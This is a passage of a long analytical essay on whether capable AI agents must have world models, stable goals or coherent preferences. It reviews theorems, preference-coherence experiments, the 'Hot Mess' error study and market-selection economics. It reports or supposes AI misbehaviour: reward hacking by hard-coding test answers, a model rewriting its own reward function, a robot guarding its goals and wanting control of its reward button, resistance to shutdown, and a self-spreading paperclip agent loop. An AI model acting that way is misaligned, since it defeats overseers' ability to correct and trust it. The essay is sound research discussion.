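Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave the agents increasing amounts of experience from random actions, and measured each agent by the deepest goals at which its average regret stayed at or below 4%. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. The models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. This suggests that the conclusion doesn't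 depend on the agent meeting the bound for every goal, although a world of 20 states is a very small test.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's policy, its complete rule for choosing actions, contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent consults a model, plans with it or represents it in any convenient form. The theorem would also apply to an impossibly large table that listed a good action for every goal and history.

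The agent may also be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, a perfect agent at depth 51 can have an error of about 0.006, six times the probability. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent changes such as the agent's destruction or shutdown. It therefore can't show that a capable agent must understand what an off switch does, though a system trained on human writing will probably learn this from the text anyway.

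The work follows a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. An agent might know that smoke and a ringing alarm occur together, and use this to reach its goals, without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know which is the cause to predict whether there can still be smoke after someone disconnects the alarm.

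In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) removes several of the assumptions. His agents can choose at random, and they only need low regret on average over a set of test goals. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because his limit on the error includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and deeper goals don't reduce that term, though in the earlier theorem they can make up for a high failure rate.

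His proof shows that low regret requires an agent to recognize the better option only when choosing the worse one would substantially lower its chance of success. In a bet where one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, an agent that takes the worse option with probability *w* has a regret of 0.4*w*/0.7. If its regret is at most 10%, it takes the worse option at most 17.5% of the time. In a bet at 51% to 49%, it could take the worse option every time and still have a regret of only about 4%.

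Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the whole state. Such an agent must remember enough to tell apart past events that call for clearly different bets, though an observer can no longer always recover the underlying probabilities. He stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. KataGo's failure to recognize when a ring of stones is doomed may be an example.

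### No comparable theorem for goals

Arguments about AI risk need more than world models. They usually assume that a system has stable goals, plans far ahead and pursues the same things in different contexts. There is no comparable theorem for any of these.

The world-model theorem falls far short of such a result. Its agent pursues whatever goal someone gives it until it gets another, so it could excel at every task and have no goal between tasks. Because the agent achieves deep goals, its behaviour has to fit together over many steps, but the theorem doesn't show that it finds those steps by searching through possible futures.

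One result that Wentworth cites counts against the need for a single utility function. If an agent's choices can depend on its internal state, the argument for coherence leads instead to something like a committee whose members each have their own utility function. The committee avoids any option that is worse for some members and better for none. The traveller who wouldn't rank Norway against Japan could be such a committee, with one member favouring each country.

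### Reward is not the same as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes a common argument that reinforcement learning fills this gap by definition. The argument is that developers train a system to get a high reward, so a highly trained system must want reward.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did before the press, which was to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The press doesn't automatically make the robot want presses. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Nothing in the robot's training so far has favoured that choice.

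Turner argues that training can select for systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that want reward above all else. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but it didn't produce people who care about that above all else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then a robot that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that likes red things would all get the same reward in training.

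He adds that a robot that cares about tidying would avoid pressing its own button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying. This offers little comfort about AI risk, because the robot is protecting its present goal from change, which is one of the means on Bostrom's list. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that such a system would probably want control of the button to stop others from changing its values.

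Some theoretical agents do maximize reward, notably AIXI, an idealized agent that needs unlimited computing power. Turner denies that real trained systems approach AIXI as a limit. He has since restricted his argument to methods that directly raise the probability of actions that earned reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the narrower, more defensible claim that current reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function.

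Turner revisited the argument in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models had begun to cheat on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. He calls this gaming the task's specification rather than pursuing the reward signal. He reports that when an Anthropic experiment gradually led a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

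But he withdrew one of his original arguments, that a system would form other goals before it learned what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already be thinking about it when that training begins to strengthen their habits of thought. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default. A commenter suggests an intermediate case, in which a model wants to "solve the task" in whatever sense the tests measure. Such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that wanted reward itself.

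### Do long tasks require goals?

Even if Turner is right, training might still produce strongly goal-directed systems with goals other than the reward. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that training on long, hard tasks will do this. He says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a behavioural sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Large engineering projects run into unforeseen problems, so a system that completes such projects has to find a way round each problem and get back on course, which is most of what he means by wanting.

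This is a good reason to expect persistence within a task, but weaker evidence for a goal that outlasts the task. A language model could answer "what should be done next, given this setback?" very well each time someone asks, and do nothing in between. The persistence would then come from the person or program that keeps asking. Some long tasks also require less persistence than they seem to. For example, a system can write a novel with foreshadowing by deciding the ending first, noting it down and then writing towards it.

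Soares could reply that the model and whatever keeps asking it questions form a combined system that wants the outcome in his sense. That seems right, but it changes the prediction, because the combined system wants whatever outcome the questions specify, and a person can replace the questions. A risk argument needs a further reason to expect that the model has a goal of its own or that the combined system would resist having its questions replaced. Researchers can measure whether trained models carry the same preferences from one context to another.

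### Strong search without a unified agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that a system without lasting goals could still be dangerous. In its story, a language model is better than people at many intellectual tasks but has no wants, no memory between questions and no motive to gain resources. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code for each idea, and runs the code.

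The model wrote this program because it looked like a good answer, not in order to become an agent. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay suggests that if the user had run it, the program might have crashed or placed some annoying orders. It might also have detected that its parts were poorly coordinated, rewritten itself, and spread across the available computers to get paperclips. On this view, the danger comes from a search good enough to find powerful and harmful plans, and an agent is one of the tools that such a search will find.

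Despite its title, the essay doesn't need optimality. The model in its story even guesses the wrong name for the command that would call it, as the essay acknowledges. The story needs a model whose suggestions work well enough to keep the loop going and are hard for people to check, and someone willing to run them. The last condition is easy to meet, because developers build such loops on purpose, as Anthropic did for its shop.

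The first condition is harder to meet. The essay assumes that a model trained to imitate ordinary text will produce far better plans than those in the text, and it admits that training did not aim at this. It also assumes that separate calls to the model, with no shared memory, would combine into a competent whole rather than accumulate mistakes. Newer training methods that reward success at tasks make strong plans more likely, but they are also the methods that might give a model goals of its own.

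The absence of a unified agent also matters in practice, because the user in the story could stop everything by not running the program, and the model did nothing to change his mind. A system with a lasting goal would have had a reason to persuade him to run it. The essay concedes that people can more easily reject a dangerous plan when no agent is pushing for it, but adds that they would have to do so every time, including when the plan looks like an ordinary improvement to a factory or a computer chip.

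## Do trained models become more consistent as they become more capable?

Theory does not settle whether training for capability gives a system stable goals, but researchers can look for such goals in language models. They have measured three kinds of consistency, and different arguments for AI risk depend on different kinds.

- Stated choices that fit together. A model lacks this if its answers favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The claim that nobody can exploit a system through trades needs it, and so does any conclusion drawn from the system's having a single utility function.
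- Choices that guide action. A model has this if it works towards the outcomes it chooses when someone asks. The argument that a system will resist shutdown or gather resources needs this, because a stated preference for staying switched on is no obstacle to anyone by itself.
- Errors that point one way. A model has this if its failures serve the same unintended end each time. The argument that a system with a wrong goal will work steadily against its operators needs this. Scattered failures can do damage too, but they don't add up to a plan.

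### Do stated choices fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known claim that consistency grows with capability. They had language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that a bigger gap between two numbers meant a more reliable choice. They reported that these utilities describe large models' choices well, that the choices are transitive, and that coherence increases with a model's size and capability. The models also had some preferences that no developer had intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

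Fitting numbers to a fixed set of choices is a fairly easy test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder one in *Incoherent Values?*. A model that prefers partly cleaning up a river to building a museum should also prefer a full clean-up to the museum. They took statements from the 2025 list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained. Each statement in a ladder was then compared with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the order of the two options swapped in half the trials.

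A model passes on a ladder and comparison statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never falls from one rung to the next. For example, rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% fail because the fifth is lower than the fourth. Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was just under 60%. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better version 97% of the time, so they could tell the rungs apart.

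The table shows the pass rates of the models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes to work through a question before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
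| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

Models didn't improve steadily with size. The middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest in both columns, and Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters scored 60%. Reasoning helped five of the six models but made GLM-4.5 worse. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may itself make choices more consistent. If so, we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes.

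The pass rates make the models look more erratic than they are. A ladder has six steps, and one dip anywhere fails it. If dips were independent, a model that dipped on only 8% of steps would pass about 61% of the time (0.92⁶). A flat curve also passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but showed a clear trend up the ladder least often, so part of its score probably comes from comparisons where it gave the same answer at every rung. Giving the same answer throughout can be sensible, since no improvement to a museum has to outweigh a human life, but it makes the ranking of models hard to interpret. These results cast doubt on the claim that coherence rises steadily with scale, but they don't show that the choices are chaotic.

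The failure rate also varied by subject. With reasoning enabled, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 39% of the time on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from.

### Orderly choices that depend on the menu

Models' choices about money look more consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C as well, at rates from 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four models.

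But Buchanan and Foster calculated these rates after averaging over both orders of the options, and the order strongly affects the choice. When the two investments were identical, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one of the two labels. This is harmless if the options are identical, but it can decide the choice between two that are nearly equal.

Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two over the other. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility. Buchanan and Foster's index for it is 1 if the odds between the original two stay the same. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

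Anyone who controls which options a model sees, and in what order, can exploit both effects. A seller who knows that a buyer's AI agent favours the first option can list its own product first, or it can add a decoy. The seller needs no money pump and little computing power. The effects decide only close choices, so each loss would be small, but an agent that makes thousands of purchases could lose a lot in total. A model can therefore pass a test of transitivity and still be exploitable by the people it deals with.

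### What does training for consistency do?

Developers could train against such inconsistencies directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that developers could compute from a model's own answers without knowing the right ones. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. Someone who sells it a $1 bet on each at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of stakes, which here is 10 cents (20 cents on two $1 bets). It is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.

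Andrews surveys others' attempts to train models to be more consistent, rather than training one. Several groups have made models' probabilities more consistent by training them on examples or directly for consistency. Chandak and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on whether capability brings coherence. They rewarded a model for forecasting real events well, and its forecasts also became harder to exploit, although they hadn't trained it for that.

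Yudkowsky's argument implies that models' forecasts should become more consistent as the models become more capable, because inconsistent forecasts are less accurate and training on accuracy can correct them. A choice between a river and a museum has no right answer that training could reward, which may be why preferences of that kind remain less consistent.

Even successful training for consistency does not determine what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of one small model towards two different attitudes to risk, and the copies closely matched their targets. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible aims.

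### Do models work for what they prefer?

A utility function might fit a model's answers perfectly and have no influence on anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about which policies to adopt and about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

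They then gave the models four writing tasks, framed as competitions: essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other. A panel of three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promises.

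If the preferred outcomes had worked as incentives, the first entry should have been better. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check that the models could vary their effort and that the judges could notice.

| First entry's prompt | Second entry's prompt | First entry won |
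|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause will benefit | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

Larger gaps between the two utilities made no difference. Even with 1,000 human lives to save, the models did no better work than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

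This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives to try harder, but weaker evidence that preferences have no influence on behaviour. Developers train models to work carefully whatever their preferences, as a professional translator does for clients she likes and clients she doesn't. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

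The experiment undermines the inference that a model with a neat utility function is a driven agent. But resisting shutdown would be more like refusing a request than writing a better essay, so the experiment doesn't test the behaviour that the shutdown argument predicts. Zhou and Ackerman also say they didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

### Do errors point one way?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

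error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if its errors average out completely. Unlike coherence in expected utility theory, this measure doesn't involve preferences.

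Suppose two models each get 40% of their answers wrong on a 100-question exam with four options per question. The first, the repeater, gives the same wrong answers to the same 40 questions every time. The second, the scatterer, gets each question right on 60% of its attempts and otherwise picks each of the three wrong options equally often.

To calculate bias and variance, we can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both models therefore have an average squared error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The scatterer's average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.133 on each wrong one. Its squared bias is 0.4² + 3 × 0.133², or 0.21, and the remaining 0.59 is variance. The table adds a third model, which also errs on 40% of its attempts at every question but always picks the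 same wrong option.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Scatterer | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |
| Errs at random, always towards the same option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |

Asking the repeater again doesn't help, but averaging several of the scatterer's answers divides its variance by the number of answers, so averaging eight would cut variance's share of its error from 73% to 26%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with OpenAI's o4-mini. They point out that averaging rarely helps an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

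### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested o4-mini, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a clearly higher share of variance than the shorter half, although the two were about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share for all except Sonnet 4. So more reasoning doesn't always raise the share, and an unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model's reasoning has become confused.

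Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there is noisy. It did so because bias fell faster than variance on the hardest questions as the models grew.

Hägele and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, where they trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their ability to head for the right place improved faster than their ability to get there without wandering.

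In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues write that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Does scatter make a model safe?

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper shifts from its technical definition of "incoherence" to the ordinary meaning, and that its experiments can't support conclusions about future alignment. A commenter on the post adds that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently, and that AI companies are competing to build models that stay on course for longer.

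The third model in the table shows how much the two meanings can differ. All its errors on a question are in the same direction, yet variance makes up 60% of its error, because switching between right and wrong answers counts as variance. An AI that sabotaged four jobs out of ten, always for the same purpose, could look mostly incoherent by this measure.

Variance's share of the error also doesn't show how large the error is. One objection to the paper uses the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error is almost all variance, but it might still pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

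The measured trends are a limited guide to the case that arguments about misaligned goals are concerned with, in which training gives a model a seriously wrong objective, because the measurements mostly don't cover it. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not given their models such an objective for these tasks. Where it does, they worry that the gap between the training objective and the intended one would come to dominate the error, as the other sources of error shrink with capability. More capable models would then fail more consistently.

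Other critics question what the experiments measured. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

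### Does capability make people coherent?

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey from a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein. One group ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. *Notes on "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment"* says Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends, and finds his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusion. The rankings may also partly reflect how many aims people can see. An ant may seem more coherent than a brilliant person with a chaotic private life because the ant has few opportunities to contradict itself.

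A related argument is that people gain influence and inner consistency in different ways. People who want more influence over events earn money, befriend powerful people and study useful subjects. People who want to settle conflicts among their own desires take long walks, go on retreats or try living differently for a while. Gaining influence mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming consistent requires self-knowledge, and time spent on one is not available for the other. Some people spend their whole lives on inner consistency and accomplish little else. Language models, like children, pick up conflicting habits from others long before they can examine them, so training that makes the models more capable need not resolve those conflicts.

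Defenders answer that this sets the standard too high. They use "coherence" to mean only that an agent doesn't keep undoing its own work, and a person who wants many things, including rest, can meet that standard. They add that developers who train models on longer tasks are training them to be coherent in this sense.

That last point closely resembles Soares's point about long tasks, and it has the same limit, because an entrepreneur can be single-minded about her company while being undecided about everything else.

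## Does competition select for rational agents?

Even if training leaves an AI system inconsistent, competition might remove the inconsistency later. Firms that make inconsistent decisions should lose money to consistent competitors, and so should firms that rely on inconsistent AI systems. Economists have debated an older version of this idea, the market selection hypothesis, since 1950, and have worked out fairly precisely when it holds for traders.

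### Better than the competition

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2002) trace the hypothesis to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who they say both believed that markets would eventually drive out anyone who didn't act as if maximizing. A shopkeeper may set her prices by habit or guesswork, but by this argument, if she is still in business after twenty years, her prices must be close to those a perfect calculation would have given.

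Alchian himself claims less than that in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argues that firms survive by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible, and that they make one by being better than their actual competitors, "not some hypothetically perfect competitors". Similarly, the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Defenders of the AI-risk arguments now make much the same point when they compare AI systems with humans rather than with an ideal agent.

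Alchian thought the survivors need not have reasoned at all. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict the traffic without assuming that any driver planned the trip.

A long record of success doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with the first winner ahead the whole time by luck alone.

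Alchian also didn't expect trial and error to lead firms to the best policy. He compared the process to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down before it can reach a higher one. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether last year's experiment helped.

### Two bettors who are both wrong

Betting gives the easiest example of what selection favors. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. Ann thinks the chance is 55% and Beth thinks it is 50%. Each starts with $100 and stakes all her money every round, dividing it between the two outcomes according to her beliefs. In the first round, Ann puts $55 on the event and $45 against it, while Beth puts $50 on each. They then split the $200 in proportion to what each staked on the outcome that occurred. If the event happens, Ann has $104.76 and Beth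 has $95.24. If it doesn't, Ann has $94.74 and Beth has $105.26.

The ratio of Ann's wealth to Beth's therefore goes up by 10% when the event happens and down by 10% when it doesn't. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each round by

0.6 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.4 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.015

After 300 rounds this adds up to about 4.5, which typically makes Ann about 90 times as rich as Beth. Luck still matters a good deal. In about a third of such contests the ratio would fall outside 17 to 500, and in about one in 250 Beth would be ahead.

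Ann wins although she is wrong, because Beth is more wrong. The price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens is the average of their two beliefs, weighted by wealth. It starts at 52.5 cents and approaches 55 cents as Ann's share of the money grows, but it won't reach the correct 60 cents unless somebody with a better estimate joins. Even then, a newcomer who knows the true probability and starts with 1% of the money would typically need about 900 rounds to become as wealthy as Ann.

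The example follows a model that *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) uses to show how a market can learn. If we treat each trader's belief as one of several rival theories, the traders' shares of wealth change by exactly the rule a statistician would use to update her probabilities for those theories. Wealth therefore shifts to the trader whose belief is least wrong, but the market can't do better than that trader.

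### When the less accurate trader wins

In the full model traders also spend part of their wealth, and a trader's fate depends on how much she saves as well as on what she believes. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index,

index = ln β − D

where β measures her patience and D measures how far her belief is from the truth. With the utility function in their example, β is simply the share of her wealth that she reinvests each round. For the event with a 60% chance and a trader who believes *q*,

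D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/*q*) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − *q*))

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses practically everything.

| Belief about the event | Share of wealth reinvested | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 95% | −0.051 |
| 55% | 95% | −0.056 |
| 50% | 95% | −0.071 |
| 50% | 98% | −0.040 |

The trader in the bottom row beats the one who knows the truth, because she saves three percentage points more. Prices then settle at her mistaken belief.

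If two traders tie for the highest index, prices may never settle. Suppose the true chance is 50%, one trader believes 40%, the other believes 60%, and they save equally. Neither has an advantage, but their fortunes still drift apart by luck. After 300 rounds, either could easily be 1,000 times richer than the other. Later, luck favours the poorer trader, and the price moves back towards that trader's belief.

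These results assume complete markets, in which people can trade away every risk that matters to them. Blume and Easley recount that earlier papers disagreed about whether accurate traders win. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldman argued in 1990 and 1991 that irrationally overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. Traders who underestimate risk buy more of the risky assets, which usually have higher average returns. Sandroni found in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some start with correct forecasts, only those whose forecasts are or become correct survive.

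Blume and Easley attribute the difference to whether the market exhausts the gains from trade, so that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Complete markets do this, and attitudes to risk then don't affect who survives. Incomplete markets may not do so, and in them a trader who is too optimistic about an investment may save so much that she outgrows better-informed rivals. Excessive pessimism has the same effect on some people. The published version, Blume and Easley (2006), includes the results for both kinds of market. The economist Tarek Coury also finds that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge on the truth, however patient the traders are. The incomplete case is more realistic, since nobody can buy insurance against most of what happens to a company.

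### Can perfect rationality be fatal?

Most of these models start with traders who already maximize expected utility, so they show which maximizers get rich, but not whether maximizers outcompete other traders.

An ideal agent can do very badly. Suppose Cara joins Ann and Beth. She knows that the event has a 60% chance, her preferences satisfy all four axioms, and she wants as much money as possible on average. While the price is 52.5 cents, every dollar she bets on the event returns $1.14 on average, so she bets all her money on it in every round. She loses everything the first time the event doesn't happen, so her chance of lasting ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and Ann outlasts her despite being misinformed. Blume and Easley exclude traders like Cara by assuming that the value a trader places on an extra dollar grows without limit as her wealth approaches zero.

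The same arithmetic applies to natural selection. Suppose a plant lives for one year and can make two kinds of seed. One kind leaves three offspring after a wet year and none after a dry year, and the other does the reverse. If 60% of years are wet, a wet-year seed leaves 1.8 offspring on average and a dry-year seed only 1.2. A plant that made only wet-year seeds would have the most offspring on average, but the first dry year would wipe out its line. A line that makes 60% wet-year seeds, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging, multiplies by 1.8 in wet years and by 1.2 in dry ones, and typically grows by about 53% a year. Yet someone who judged each seed separately would say that the plant makes the wrong choice 40% of the time.

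An animal's choices can also look inconsistent because the observer has misread the situation. Suppose a bird needs ten units of food by nightfall or it will starve. One bush has six units and is safe. Another has ten, but there is a 10% chance that a hawk will catch the bird there. If these are the only bushes, and the bird can feed at each only once, it should choose the one with the hawk. Suppose there is also a third bush, which is safe and has four units. The bird should now go to the first bush instead, because it can get ten units by feeding at both safe bushes. An observer who recorded only the bird's first choices would conclude that an inferior option had reversed its preference between the other two. Buchanan and Foster found a similar effect in language models choosing between investments, but the extra investment gave the models no such reason to change.

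In both cases selection rewards the result, which may come from choices that violate a textbook rule. A defender of the coherence argument can fairly reply that the bird is coherent once we describe its options properly, and that the plant's line is coherent if we treat growth of the line as the goal. But then we need to know what selection rewards before we can say what behaviour is coherent.

Selection can also fail to remove strategies that really are inferior. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) models games in which players with higher scores leave more descendants who play the same way. Some players inherit a rule of choosing the best reply to whatever the previous generation did. These optimizers don't necessarily drive out players who inherit a strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, because the optimizers always respond a generation late.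 In rock-paper-scissors, for example, they play paper if the previous generation played rock, but paper loses if the other players now play scissors.

### Why boards and parliaments still vote

Company boards that decide by majority vote can end up with circular preferences, like the directors choosing among three factory sites. Democracies can do the same over time. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, only because different parties have won. Firms and states face strong competition, yet many still decide by voting.

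Presumably the cycles do firms little harm, or voting brings benefits that outweigh the harm. An owner who replaced the board with one decisive person would get consistent preferences, but she would lose the other directors' knowledge and their power to stop a bad plan. Alchian's point about actual competitors suggests a further reason, which is that an occasional cycle puts no firm at a disadvantage if all its rivals also have boards that vote.

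The last reason may also apply to AI. If most firms in an industry rent the same few models, a flaw in those models hurts every firm about equally, and no firm loses customers to a rival because of it. Competition would remove the flaw only if some firm had a model without it, or if the losses grew large enough to make human workers a better choice than the model.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that if selection is the reason to believe that firms maximize profit, then economists should build their theories on selection itself, not on the profit maximization it produces in some circumstances. Blume and Easley, who later analysed selection among firms, concluded that his concern was justified. AI forecasters face the same problem when they start by assuming an ideal agent and cite competition to justify the assumption.

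### Will competition turn tools into agents?

A more specific forecast is that competition will favour AI systems that act over systems that only advise. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the term "tool AI", used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do, whereas an agent would also do the driving.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. People want the profit from a trade more than good advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds. Requiring a person to approve each step also limits how fast the process can get. If human oversight takes up half the time in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Gwern adds that human approval can become worthless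 as programs improve. In chess contests where each team combined people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, more and more victories came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that acting makes a system smarter. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same effort. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but became superhuman by playing games and learning from the results. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions.

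The economic argument seems sound for fast, repetitive work. The argument about intelligence proves less than it appears to, because Gwern uses "action" so broadly that it includes a neural network giving more weight to some words of a sentence than to others. Doing this improves a translation program but gives it no more reason to resist shutdown. The short proof, as Gwern says, requires enough data for the agent to learn when to act, so it doesn't show that the agent will be cheaper to build. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how one trains a tool. Gwern was struck that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, could play the part of an agent so well. This evidence weakens the argument that tools can't be very capable, but it also makes it more plausible that somebody will turn a capable tool into an agent.

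### Services instead of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that meeting the demand for advanced AI doesn't require a general agent. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform bounded tasks, such as translating, designing or testing. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can keep improving and eventually cover everything a general agent could do. Agents are one kind of product among others in this model. Even if each service is a rational agent in its narrow task, the collection need not act as if it had one utility function.

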